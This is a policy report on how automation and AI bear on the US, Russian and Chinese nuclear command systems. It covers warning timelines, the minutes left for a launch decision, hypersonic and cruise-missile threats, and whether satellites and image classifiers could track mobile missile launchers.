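# Pressures to automate the US, Chinese and Russian nuclear arsenals

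## How is a nuclear launch decided, and which steps can machines do?

The United States, Russia and China own about nine-tenths of the world's nuclear warheads. Each has a large nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system, made up of satellites, radars, computers, radio links, written procedures and people. Its leaders would use this system to learn of an attack, decide what to do and send orders to their forces. Machines have been part of NC3 since the 1950s, when the United States built its first radars to warn of Soviet bombers. Automation, meaning a machine doing a step that a person used to do, is therefore much older than modern artificial intelligence, and much of it uses no AI.

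So far as outsiders know, no government has let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The US, Chinese and Russian governments all say that people will keep making that decision. The US Congress has made it policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear orders, according to the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations*. Machines already do much of the work before and after the decision, including detecting missiles, sorting data, transmitting orders and steering warheads. The debate over automating the arsenals is mostly about these steps, and about how much a person still decides once machines have supplied the facts and the options.

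Writers on the subject use three terms for a person's role in the process. With a human in the loop, a machine cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the machine can act without approval, but a person can stop it. With a human out of the loop, a person can neither approve nor stop the action. Each term applies to one action at a time, and a launch consists of many actions, so a single term may not describe the whole launch.

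### Detection and assessment

The American chain is the best documented. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a report for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), reconstructs it from official papers and interviews with former officials. The first sign of a missile launch would be heat from the rocket's plume. The satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System watch the whole surface of the Earth, detect the plume of a large rocket almost at once and send the data to ground stations. The stations process the data and pass it to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian body in Colorado; to Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Nebraska, which runs the nuclear forces; and to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Some minutes later, radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts would detect the missiles in flight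 and estimate where they came from and where they would land.

*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes a 2011 instruction, which later orders may have replaced, that divides warning into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means picking out a launch from aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites. Discrimination means using information such as the missile's bearing and location to work out whether it threatens anything the United States cares about. Notification sends the result to the command centres, from computer to computer or by voice. Each report travels over both a fast link that would not survive an attack and a slow one that might, and a program deletes the second copy when it arrives.

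None of this needed machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from examples. A trained classifier might distinguish a plume from glare better than fixed rules do, but if it were tuned to miss nothing, it would still report some things that are not there. According to the instruction, operators can adjust the rate of anomalous reports, but the potential for them "can never be eliminated". American commanders accept more false reports in exchange for faster warning of short-range missiles fired at troops abroad, but they demand unambiguous warning of an attack on the homeland.

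In the network that warns troops abroad, an operator in peacetime must take two separate actions, such as pressing the release button twice, before a missile report goes out. In a crisis the site commander may reduce this to one, which would weaken the check when a false report would do the most harm. People also read reports aloud over a conference line and poll the recipients, and they can pass the data by voice if the computers fail. The instruction also mentions "walkers", who Hayes thinks are probably officers going from console to console to reconcile what the screens show.

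STRATCOM told Congress in 2025 that the United States would keep a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions" on nuclear use (quoted in Mishra and Reiner, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*). This broad promise is hard to reconcile with the older instruction, which allows the "sensor system and or operator" to generate and release a notification. If that wording still holds, either some notifications are released without a person's approval or STRATCOM does not count them as critical. The promise's scope depends largely on who decides which actions are critical.

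The next step is to assess whether the attack is real. The US looks for "dual phenomenology", meaning that two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, here infrared satellites and radar, both report the attack. Sunlight on clouds may cause a false alarm in one but is unlikely to cause one in both. Computers correlate the data from the two. Warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM then tell their commanders how confident they are in the warning, taking into account information the sensors cannot provide, such as intelligence reports and whether the US is already in a crisis with the apparent attacker.

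Newer software is already used in this step. Mishra and Reiner describe Pathfinder, a NORAD system that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors, which were previously kept in separate systems. They report, based on NORAD's own account, that it lets operators assess threats faster, but faster assessments are not necessarily more accurate. Better software also can't make up for a missing sensor. Launch dates for new US warning satellites have slipped to as late as 2029 (Bridges 2026, *Space Force Retires Aging Warning Satellites*), and the Space Force now proposes to cancel the polar ones and use satellites in lower orbits instead.

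### The conference and the decision

If the warning looks serious, officials begin a call known as an emergency conference. Robert Kehler, a former head of STRATCOM, described to Knight-Boyle a "graduated set of activities" that starts with advisers and adds more senior people and, if necessary, the president. In a sudden massive attack, the duty officer at the Pentagon or the STRATCOM commander would probably bring in the president immediately. The call becomes a nuclear decision conference, which has its own formal procedure, only when the president wants to discuss strike options.

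The machines used at this step have long been telephones, displays and encrypted links. AI could add decision support, which is software that sorts or assesses information or proposes options for the person who decides. Mishra and Reiner forecast that military systems will generate and compare several courses of action in seconds, but they do not claim that any nuclear command does this today.

Only the US president can order a nuclear launch. He need not consult anyone, and no one can veto him. He chooses from options in a binder called the Black Book, which are prepared in advance through a long planning process. The president first issues guidance on what nuclear weapons are for. The defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff turn it into more detailed instructions. Military planners then match weapons to targets by yield, range and accuracy, while lawyers check the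 result against the law of armed conflict. The planners revise the plan continually. For example, they remove silos that Russia has dismantled and may add new ones it has built.

Software that helped to find the targets, rank them or draft the options would shape the president's choice months before a crisis, even if a person were involved in every later step.

The choice between launching on warning and riding out an attack sets the demands on every earlier step in the chain. Under launch on warning, a country fires back after its sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads explode. A country that rides out the attack retaliates only after absorbing it. A leader can accept that delay if he trusts his second-strike force, the weapons that would survive a first strike. The less he trusts it, the more he depends on sensors, software and quick communications. Knight-Boyle notes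 that an American president might order a launch before radars had confirmed what the satellites saw, in which case the second check in dual phenomenology would come too late to inform his decision.

### Authentication, transmission and launch

The president must prove that the order is his, using codes on a card he is supposed to carry. The command centre then turns the order into an Emergency Action Message and sends it to missile launch centres, submarines and bombers. The crews check it against their own sealed codes and carry out the launch procedure. Machine learning has little to offer in authentication, because a code either matches or does not. It may help predict which radio or relay is about to fail, which Mishra and Reiner consider an established use.

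Aircraft back up the fixed command posts. The US E-6B can relay the president's order, and can also launch land-based Minuteman III missiles if the control centres on the ground are out of action. Russia keeps Sirena-M rockets at Yurya that carry no warheads and serve as back-up transmitters of launch codes, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). It also has Perimeter, a Soviet-built system for passing on a launch order if the leadership is dead. Once a ballistic missile has left its silo, its onboard guidance steers it to the target and nobody can call it back.

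Some of the automation in these last steps exists to prevent a launch. During the Cold War, the United States prepared for the possible loss of its president partly by giving certain commanders authority in advance to use nuclear weapons. The last formal grant of this kind seems to have ended in 1992. American submarine crews could still technically fire without a code from outside until 1997, when the Defense Department finished fitting a coded lock to their missiles. Knight-Boyle attributes the return of authority to the president partly to better warning and communications. Those systems and the locks helped shift discretion from officers to the president.

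The sequence above starts when the military alerts the president to a possible attack. The president can also order a strike himself when no missile is in the air. The warning system then plays no part, and machines contribute only through the intelligence he has read, the options in the binder and the transmission of the order.

### How Russia and China differ

*Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that a launch order from President Putin needs a second signature, from the defence minister or the chief of the General Staff, and that these three men are thought to hold the only briefcases that can authorise nuclear use. Russia's published 2024 doctrine lists "reliable data" on a ballistic missile attack against Russia or its allies among the conditions for nuclear use, so a report from sensors is in itself a stated ground for retaliation.

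China's chain involves more physical labour. China stores nearly all of its warheads apart from their launchers, so in a crisis soldiers would have to move and mount many of them. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) describes six alert stages, from everyday readiness up to a formal launch order from the Central Military Commission, through which Xi Jinping commands the armed forces. The Pentagon believes that China is moving towards launch on warning, which Chinese texts call early warning counterstrike. Kristensen and colleagues think the new silos and warning satellites are also compatible with the old policy, since a country may want to be able to launch quickly without planning to launch on warning.

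The newest FAS figures for the size of the arsenals are in *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), which the team has since updated to 2026. The number of American submarines on alert comes from the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *United States of America* and is about five years old.

| Country | Warheads in military stockpile | Of which deployed | Forces on alert | Who may order use |
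|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | about 4,400 | about 1,796 | Silo and submarine missiles, ready within minutes | President, with one of two officials cosigning |
| United States | about 3,700 | about 1,770 | Land-based missiles, and four or five submarines at sea | President alone |
| China | about 620 | perhaps 34 | "Moderate" alert, with most warheads in storage | Central Military Commission |

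FAS estimates that the United States, Russia, Britain and France together have about 2,100 warheads on high alert, but does not divide the total by country. Kristensen and Korda (2026) say in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, that nearly all of them are Russian or American. The Chinese figure of 34 is uncertain because it rests partly on what US officials have told the researchers in private about submarine patrols, and nobody has confirmed it.

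### Four kinds of automation

"AI in nuclear command" can refer to very different machines. The oldest kind follows rules written by an engineer, such as reporting a launch if a heat source has a certain brightness and moves in a certain way. The same input always gives the same output, so a tester can check the program line by line. Mishra and Reiner say that missile warning still relies on this type of software, with human operators validating its reports, and that planners have preferred it for nuclear work because they can see how it reaches its results. Their categories are not entirely clear, though. They list expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgement, among the machines whose output is always the same for a given input, but a page later they say that expert systems improve through experience.

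Engineers train a machine-learning classifier on many labelled images or signals, and it learns the features that distinguish a truck from a missile launcher, or a submarine from a whale. It can pick up patterns that no engineer thought to write down, but its makers often cannot say why it gave a particular answer, or how it will behave on something unlike its training examples.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are too "brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that feeds nuclear decisions, according to John Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who worked on military AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), he also writes that people underestimate the risk they pose. An analyst far from NC3 might use one to summarise reports, and the summary might end up in an assessment that reaches the president without any mention that a language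 model was used.

The last kind is autonomous vehicles, which are aircraft, boats or submarines that navigate without a crew and in some cases search for targets. Keeping a person in the loop depends on radio contact as much as on policy, because a person can stop a vehicle only while a signal can reach it, and radio signals travel poorly through water.

Rule-based automation is well established in nuclear warning systems, and machine learning is very likely used in support tasks, but no public evidence shows a learning system helping to decide on a launch. Experts appear to contradict each other on how much AI is already in NC3. Shanahan sees no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. Mishra and Reiner write that automation and AI have been part of nuclear operations for decades, and Kristensen and Korda call it clear that AI and machine learning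 now contribute to many NC3 systems. They differ partly because Mishra and Reiner count rule-based warning software as AI, and partly because Shanahan is referring only to AI placed directly in NC3. He regards AI in neighbouring systems as all but certain. The remaining uncertainty comes from a lack of evidence, since secrecy prevents outsiders from checking. Kristensen and Korda say only that observers assume AI is used mainly for support work, such as predictive maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, and not for launch authority, targeting or advice in a crisis.

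### Where AI touches nuclear risk

AI can also affect the nuclear balance from outside the chain. *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), sorts the interactions between AI and nuclear weapons into those in the command system, those in the structure of the nuclear balance, and those that come through conventional forces.

AI could upset the nuclear balance without automating any part of the command system described above. The balance depends on whether each side's weapons would survive an attack. If AI helped one country find another's mobile launchers or submerged submarines, the second country would have reason to doubt its second-strike force, even if both had promised to keep people in charge of launch. Shanahan regards such tracking as one of the most destabilising possibilities, and more so if a country combined it with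 faster, more automated launch procedures.

The third area is entanglement, the mixing of nuclear and conventional forces, sensors or links, so that an attack on one may look like an attack on the other. An AI-enabled conventional weapon, or a cyberattack planned with the help of software, might hit something used for both nuclear and conventional operations.

According to CNAS, the danger in each case depends on what role people keep, whether an AI system becomes a single point of failure, and whether AI favours attack or defence. The American warning satellites show how the areas can overlap. Hayes points out that the same satellites and ground stations feed both the network that warns troops of short-range missiles and the one that warns the president of a nuclear attack. An enemy in a regional war might attack them only to cut off the warnings to troops, but Washington would see its nuclear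 warning fail too.

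## How much time do leaders have, and what is shortening it?

A president who wants to launch on warning has to act before the enemy's warheads arrive, and other people's work takes up most of the minutes before they do. A subtraction gives what is left for the decision itself:

time to decide = flight time − (detection + assessment + conference + transmission + launch)

The most detailed public figures come from Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a disarmament specialist at Princeton. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, Blair (2019) listed minute by minute what the Americans would do if Russia attacked with intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). A satellite detects the missiles' exhaust plumes one minute after launch. By minute 4, the warning teams must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence in the threat. By minute 10, officers have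 reached the president, brought in whichever advisers they can find and briefed him. If he decides by minute 17, the Pentagon can check his identity and send the order by minute 20. Missile crews need two minutes to verify the order and unlock their missiles, which leave their silos over the next five minutes. The first Russian warheads explode at minute 27.

27 − (1 + 3 + 6 + 3 + 7) = 7 minutes

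Other estimates range from two minutes to ten. Blair gave the president at most ten in The Japan Times (2017). The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, reports that some analysts put the figure below ten. In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, Lewis allows two or three minutes at best. The overhead is so large that small disagreements about it matter a great deal. If the conference took two minutes longer, the president would lose more than a quarter of Blair's seven minutes. Nobody has timed the sequence in a real attack, and Blair notes that senior advisers sometimes fail to join the emergency call in time.

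A president who waits for both kinds of sensor to agree may also have less than the seven minutes. In Blair's timeline, ground radars detect the missiles between minutes 10 and 15. If they do so at minute 15, he has two minutes left to act on confirmed information, which is close to Lewis's figure.

A missile from a submarine near the American coast might arrive in about 15 minutes, half the time of one from Russia, according to the Congressional Research Service. The table applies Blair's allowances for an ICBM attack to both cases.

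| Minutes | ICBM from Russia | Missile from a submarine close in |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 27 | 15 |
| Detection | 1 | 1 |
| Assessment | 3 | 3 |
| Conference and briefing | 6 | 6 |
| Authentication and transmission | 3 | 3 |
| Launch | 7 | 7 |
| Left for the decision | 7 | −5 |

The negative number means that the president could not launch the land-based missiles in time, however quickly he decided. His staff would hurry, and if they briefed him in one minute instead of six, the number would rise to zero.

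A submarine might aim at Washington instead of the silos. The president would then have to send the order before he is killed, but the missiles could launch later, so the time needed to launch them doesn't count and he has 15 − 13 = 2 minutes. This scenario, known as the decapitation problem, explains much of the anxiety about short flight times. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) warns that if the president is killed before acting, getting a valid order from a successor will be very difficult.

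The same deductions reduce the time Russian and Chinese leaders have to decide. In Russia, getting the second signature also takes time. China can launch on warning only with whatever part of its force it keeps loaded.

### Shorter flights

Missiles have been able to fly between Russia and the United States in about 30 minutes since the 1950s. By 1957, the Soviet Union had one that could reach the United States in less than that (Cortino and Murphy, 2026, *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*). Distance and ballistics limit how short the flight can be, so an attacker who wants a much shorter one has to launch from closer or use a flatter path.

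A ballistic missile normally climbs far above the atmosphere, because a high arc carries it furthest for its fuel. On a depressed trajectory it stays much lower and arrives sooner, but has less range. Gronlund and Wright (1992), in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, calculated that this could cut submarine missiles' flight times to roughly the time bombers need to escape from their bases or ICBMs need to launch. The flatter path also puts more stress on the rocket, heats the warhead more as it comes down and makes it less accurate. Gronlund and Wright concluded that the American and former Soviet missiles of the time could still carry out such attacks.

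The CIA had judged in *Depressed Trajectories* (1982) that Soviet submarines were unlikely to fire missiles on such trajectories. It thought it more plausible that a few boats would move closer to the coast and fire on ordinary trajectories. This is compatible with the other assessment, which concerns what the missiles could do rather than what Soviet commanders were likely to do with them.

Depressed trajectories and submarines close to their targets both shorten a missile's flight. Better software cannot lengthen it, and a president who would have had two minutes to decide has none if the missile arrives two minutes sooner. But strategists were already worried about both threats in the 1980s, so neither is evidence that the time has shrunk recently.

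### Hypersonic gliders

The newer worry is hypersonic weapons, which manoeuvre through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. The long-range type is a glider that a rocket lifts and releases. Cortino and Murphy make the usual claim that Russia designed its version, Avangard, to defeat missile defences and to hit quickly enough that decision time "will be greatly reduced".

At intercontinental range, hypersonic gliders generally don't arrive sooner than ballistic missiles. An ordinary ICBM warhead is also hypersonic, and it spends most of its flight in space, where there is no air to slow it, while a glider loses speed to drag throughout its glide. Tracy and Wright (2020), in *Modelling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, simulated such flights and found that gliders cover intercontinental distances more slowly than comparable ballistic missiles on depressed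 (flattened) trajectories. A glider might still keep pace with a missile on a high arc, but a country that only wanted its warheads to arrive sooner would do better to flatten the trajectory of a missile it already owned.

Ground radars do detect gliders later, because gliders fly lower and stay below the radar's horizon for longer. An object 1,000 kilometres up comes into a radar's line of sight about 3,700 kilometres away, while a glider at 50 kilometres does so at about 800. At six kilometres a second, the radar would have some ten minutes to track the first object and little more than two to track the glider. 38 North's *Assessing the Maneuverability of North Korea’s KN-23/Hwasong-11A SRBM* (2026) describes the same effect with short-range missiles, which can stay below the radar horizon for longer by flying low and then use fins to steer in the denser air.

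In Blair's timeline, late radar detection would lengthen the assessment step. The satellites would still report the launch at minute 1, since the glider rides up on a large rocket. Tracy and Wright found that gliders remain visible to existing sensors, which makes sense because air friction keeps them hot. The president would have as much time as before, but if the radars detected nothing until after minute 17, he would have to choose between acting on the satellite data alone and waiting until it was too late to launch the ICBMs.

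Gliders can also turn in flight, which makes their targets harder to predict. Once a ballistic warhead is coasting, its path shows roughly where it will land, and Blair says computers refine the predicted targets while the president deliberates. With a glider, officers might be unable to tell him whether it was heading for the silos, the capital or a naval base. This matters because an attack on the silos is the main reason to launch quickly. If a handful of gliders were heading somewhere unknown, he might not need to hurry at all, but his advisers could not assure him of that.

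A ballistic missile carrying a manoeuvring warhead on a depressed trajectory can have the same effect as a glider, and Wright (2023) takes that combination as the proper comparison for gliders. Shorter ranges leave everyone less time, whatever the weapon. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, point out that American bases in the Asia-Pacific and the far north benefit less from the great distances between the United States and China or Russia. They also cite an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, who said that his country had 30 to 45 seconds in May 2025 to judge whether an incoming Indian cruise missile was nuclear.

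### Attacks from an unexpected direction, or without warning

A fractional orbital bombardment system puts a warhead into low orbit and brings it down before it completes a full circuit of the Earth. The Soviet Union deployed one from 1969 to 1983, and in 2021 US officials said that China had tested a glider on a similar path. Such a system is attractive because its warhead can approach the United States from the south, while American warning radars mostly face north and out over the oceans.

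At the low-orbit speed of about 470 kilometres a minute, a southern approach of some 30,000 kilometres would take over an hour, twice the flight time of an ICBM. Infrared satellites would detect the launch as usual, but analysts might take the rocket for a satellite launcher, and if no radar lay along the path, they would have no radar data to check this against. Assessment may therefore use up all the extra time. More sensors facing south would help, but faster software would help only if the sensors had already detected something.

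Stealthy cruise missiles are the slowest weapons in this group but may give no warning. They fly low, like small aircraft, without the bright plume that satellites detect. A typical one would need more than an hour to cover 1,000 kilometres. Blair thought that Russian stealthy cruise missiles fired from quiet submarines off the American coast would probably escape detection all the way to their targets. In that case, leaders would have no time to decide how to respond before the missiles hit.

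Launch on warning is no defence against such an attack, because it comes without warning. A government that fears this kind of attack needs forces and commanders that can survive a surprise, or sensors that can detect a small, low-flying object. Su and colleagues report that China is thought to be building radars for that purpose. Machine learning could plausibly help distinguish a cruise missile from birds, waves and civil aircraft. This pressure to automate would exist even if flight times stayed the same.

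### Attacks on the sensors

Damage to the warning system could cost more time than any new missile. Suppose an attacker had disabled the infrared satellites. The first sign of an ICBM attack would then come from the radars, at minute 10 at the earliest in Blair's timeline instead of minute 1, and the sum would become:

27 − (10 + 3 + 6 + 3 + 7) = −2 minutes

The president would lose all seven minutes even if the attacker used no faster weapons. The calculation exaggerates in one respect, because losing several satellites would itself alert commanders, so they might assemble the conference early. Losing the satellites would also make them more inclined to believe whatever the radars then showed.

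The American system has procedures for smaller losses. Under the 2011 instruction that Hayes analysed, stations in the network that warns troops abroad must immediately report any outage they expect to last more than two minutes. That network counts a region as fully covered only if two satellites can see it from different angles. If both main ground stations for strategic warning fail, operators switch to contingency rules for releasing reports. If only the slower backup links survived, assessing and transmitting warnings would use up more of the missiles' flight time.

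Hackers could do similar harm without destroying anything. Cortino and Murphy warn that an opponent might use AI to disrupt sensor data or orders, causing confusion and slowing reactions. They add that an opponent might also use it to harass parts of the system in a way that looks like the start of an attack by someone else. People who doubt what their screens show need longer to assess it, but they may also decide that there is no time to resolve the doubt. Su and colleagues mention anti-satellite weapons as a further threat, which a group of states without nuclear weapons has raised in the review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

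No attacker has tried any of this against an American president while missiles were in flight, so the size of the effect is a guess. But satellites and data links are the factor in decision time that has plainly changed since the Cold War, while the flight time of an ICBM has stayed the same.

### Can AI buy time?

The case for AI starts with the steps that involve processing information, which it might speed up. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former senior director for arms control on the US National Security Council, suggested in a personal capacity that AI might detect an attack faster and combine intelligence from many sources more quickly, and perhaps more accurately, than people can. He argued that saving even a few minutes would matter a lot. Su and colleagues likewise write that faster processing of live data could give leaders more time to respond.

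Blair's figures show how much there is to gain. Software can do little about the first minute, in which the rocket has to become visible, or the seven that crews and missiles need at the end. It might shorten the three minutes of assessment and some of the six for the conference and briefing, though part of that conference consists of waking people up. If it halved both, the overhead would fall by 4.5 minutes:

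27 − (1 + 1.5 + 3 + 3 + 7) = 11.5 minutes

That would be a large improvement on seven minutes, but the extra time would come at the beginning, when the president would have only satellite data. The radars still could not detect the missiles before minute 10, because the missiles would be below their horizon. The president would have more time to think, call advisers and ask questions, but would not get confirmation any sooner.

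Critics reply that the gain may not last. Military planners who know that the briefing ends earlier may want the order earlier, so that more missiles are safely out of their silos. A rival may respond to a faster American system by moving submarines closer. The net effect is then:

change in time to decide = minutes saved by software − minutes by which planners advance the deadline − minutes by which rivals shorten the flight

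Suppose, for illustration, that software saves 4.5 minutes, but planners move the deadline three minutes earlier and an opponent's warheads arrive three minutes sooner. The president would then have 5.5 minutes to decide, 1.5 fewer than before the software was introduced. Some Chinese writing already claims that AI could cut American decisions to 90 seconds, and an opponent who believed that would have a reason to speed up as well.

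Leaders may also not use all the time they have. A president with 11 minutes to decide might take only three if shown a confident AI recommendation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (June 2025) reports on a February 2025 workshop of 30 officials, academics and other specialists. Some thought it would be useful to give leaders more time to decide. Others feared that AI analysis would encourage leaders to decide faster and so speed up a conflict.

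The report's main finding on this point was that the expected gains in decision time and stability "remain untested against alternative approaches" that might achieve as much with less risk. The United States had no agreed guidance or measures for judging a proposed use of AI in NC3, or for comparing it with a change of doctrine. Officials who promise more time are therefore making a prediction. The report summarizes a discussion, not an experiment, so it gives no reason to think that the gain would be zero.

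Participants were also less worried about AI output that people can check at leisure than about output that is meant to support a rapid decision and that nobody can check. Software that saves minutes during an attack belongs to the second group, which makes the forecast harder to fulfil. If officers spend two minutes verifying the output, the saving in the example falls from 4.5 minutes to 2.5. If they skip the check, they have to trust the software. Su and colleagues add that greater reliance on AI may produce more false alarms, which take up the time of everyone in the chain.

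Neither side of the debate has much evidence. Automation could save a little time, but most of the delay comes from physical or human steps. The predicted reactions are plausible, but rivals would need years to change how they deploy their submarines, and they might have done so anyway.

### Needing less time

The workshop participants noted that governments can give leaders more time to decide in other ways. The simplest is to stop trying to launch their missiles before incoming warheads land. American officials often call this "launch under attack", meaning that several independent sensors have reported the attack. Su and colleagues consider the term misleading because the missiles would leave before any warhead had exploded.

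In Blair's timeline, only the land-based missiles need an order by minute 17. American submarines begin firing between minutes 35 and 40, after Russian warheads have started to explode, and bombers based in the United States release their weapons 8 to 12 hours after the Russian launch. NTI, a Washington group that works on nuclear risk, puts the launch process at two minutes for ICBMs and twelve for submarine missiles. Submarines can take longer because an enemy that cannot find them cannot destroy their missiles before launch. If the president were prepared to lose the silos, he would not have to decide before the Russian warheads arrived. He could wait as long as the command system and the surviving forces held out, which would give him more time than any software could.

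The United States could keep its ICBMs but plan never to fire them on warning alone. It could scrap them, as some nuclear strategists urged in 2017, according to The Japan Times. Or it could put some on trucks, so that an attacker would not know where to aim. Su and colleagues describe a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that proposed road-mobile missiles, mainly in case new sensors exposed the submarines. All these plans depend on AI not making submarines and trucks easy to find.

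Retaliation also depends on a command system that works after an attack. A submarine at sea is of little use if the president is dead and his successor can't be reached, or if the radio links are down. Cortino and Murphy write that experts frequently question whether the American links would survive. The large American airborne command post, a converted airliner, is not due to be replaced until the mid to late 2030s. A government that gave up launch on warning would therefore care less about assessing warnings faster and more about spare command posts, rugged radios and a clear line of succession. It might still automate some of this, for example by letting software reroute messages around damaged links.

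Defenders of prompt launch argue that it helps deter a first strike, because an attacker gains less if the missiles may leave their silos before its warheads arrive. During the Cold War, American planners wanted to be able to retaliate even if thousands of warheads were arriving with little warning. The Soviet Union might have been more tempted to attack if it had been sure of catching the ICBMs in their silos. Launching early also avoids relying on a damaged command system, and on a presidential successor who may never have seen the Black Book of nuclear strike options.

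The Congressional Research Service describes another argument, that having the option to launch promptly does not oblige the president to use it. He can wait for better information, and in present conditions he and his advisers would be unlikely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack. On this view, having both prompt and delayed options gives him more freedom and strengthens deterrence.

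Opponents answer that the United States received several false warnings of attack during the Cold War, and that a president who had acted on one within 30 minutes would have started a nuclear war. They argue that a president who could not launch so quickly would have to wait for the facts, and doubt that one who could would feel free to wait. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, described the system as "designed for speed and decisiveness" and not for debate.

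The two sides disagree partly about how a president would behave with seven minutes left, which nobody can know, and partly about how much of the force would survive if he waited. The second question is easier to study. If the submarines are safe and an order can reach them, the United States could do without the weapons that prompt launch would save.

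## Can AI help find and destroy an opponent's nuclear forces?

A country's ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack depends mostly on its submarines and truck-mounted missiles, because silos stay in one place and are visible in commercial satellite images. If AI made the mobile weapons easy to find, an opponent might attempt a counterforce attack, which targets a country's nuclear weapons and their command system rather than its cities. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the policy researcher Nikita Lalwani called an attack that destroys the entire arsenal a "splendid first strike."

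A government that doubts its weapons would survive may adopt launch on warning. It may send its missile trucks and submarines out of their bases at the first sign of a crisis, which the other side could mistake for preparations to attack. Or it may arrange retaliation in advance, by giving officers authority to fire or by building something like Perimeter. It might do any of this even if the opponent could not disarm it, because nobody can rehearse a disarming strike and cautious planners assume the worst.

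Before the present AI boom, *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) recounted an argument by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press that AI and robotics could make it possible to track an arsenal in real time and strike it quickly and accurately. Since then, satellites have become much cheaper and more numerous, and image-recognition software has improved. Tactics for hiding nuclear forces have changed less, but many still work.

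### Tracking a missile truck

Russia and China, unlike the United States, keep some of their ICBMs on trucks that can leave their garrisons in a crisis. According to AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, these launchers are extremely difficult to track for long enough to strike, but easy to destroy with accurate and current position data. An attacker has to detect the truck, recognise it, work out where it is going and get a weapon there before it leaves.

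Satellite cameras need daylight and a fairly clear sky. Over land, they have both about 30% of the time on average, according to *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024). Fetter and Sankaran used hourly weather records to check when cameras could have observed two American submarine bases and two bomber bases in 2021. All four were visible together for only 64 hours, or 0.7% of the year. This matters because an attacker who wants to disarm a country has to find all its nuclear forces at once, and software cannot locate a truck in an image if clouds hide it.

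Satellites also stay over a target only briefly. The American company Planet has 21 high-resolution SkySat satellites, which together pass over a given target about six times a day. If the passes were evenly spaced, a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour could travel 160 kilometres between them. Planet intends to increase this to 30 passes a day, which would cut the distance to 32 kilometres.

Radar works at night and through cloud. Synthetic-aperture radar uses the satellite's own motion to build a detailed image, while moving-target radar detects vehicles by the change in frequency of their echoes. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office studied a constellation of 21 large radar satellites for tracking missile launchers. It would have cost $66–95 billion to build and run for 20 years, and could have imaged a given area at one-metre resolution only 20–40% of the time. Reaching 75% would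 have taken 88 satellites, with each extra one costing about $1 billion.

Companies now build small radar satellites for $5–15 million each. Each satellite surveys the ground at roughly a hundredth of the rate of the CBO's design, but Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands of them could watch the Earth's surface persistently. A thousand at $10 million each would cost $10 billion before launch and operation, which a major power could afford. *AI and ISR*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that even a moderately sized constellation could cover most plausible deployment areas almost continuously. Closing the gap between passes is increasingly a matter of paying for enough satellites, and this gap is probably the obstacle that will last the least time.

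A missile truck can still hide from radar. Moving-target radar loses it when it parks, and the crew can jam the radar, put a radar-absorbing cover over the truck or hide it in a tunnel. Drones could look more closely, but they cannot fly over Russia or China in peacetime and would have to get past air defences in a war. The stealthy American drones that might get past them were still experimental in 2024.

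Satellites can also locate a launcher from its radio transmissions if several of them pick up the same signal. The crew can make this harder by sending very short bursts, changing frequency often, or using landlines or laser links instead. Fetter and Sankaran point out that generative AI could help the side that is hiding by producing realistic false transmissions, and that an army could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for every real one.

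AI helps an attacker most by classifying images, because there are too many for human analysts to examine. But the software would have to be extremely accurate. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that a program that mistook only 0.01% of other vehicles for launchers could still produce about 100 false targets for each real one. This implies about a million other vehicles per launcher, or repeated sightings of fewer. If the attacker could narrow the search to an area with only 10,000 vehicles, the same program would report about one false target. Knowing where the launchers usually go may therefore be as useful as having a better classifier.

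An experimental US Air Force program shows how such software can fail. Engineers had trained it on images of a single missile taken from an oblique angle. When testers gave it images of several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time, but its estimated success rate was 90%. The overestimate matters because a commander who knew the true figure could call off the attack. Opponents can also cause errors on purpose. Researchers have made classifiers mislabel images by altering them in ways people cannot notice, and an image that fools one program often fools others. In 2020 researchers defeated 13 recently proposed defences against this. Today's models are far better than the ones in these tests, but they would face the same shortage of realistic examples, since an army need not reveal its best deceptions in peacetime exercises.

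The Soviet Union took a simpler approach in the 1980s, when it worked on a mobile ICBM in a vehicle that looked exactly like a common goods lorry and weighed about the same as a loaded one. Even with the best satellite images, analysts could not have told it apart from the hundreds of thousands of lorries on Soviet roads.

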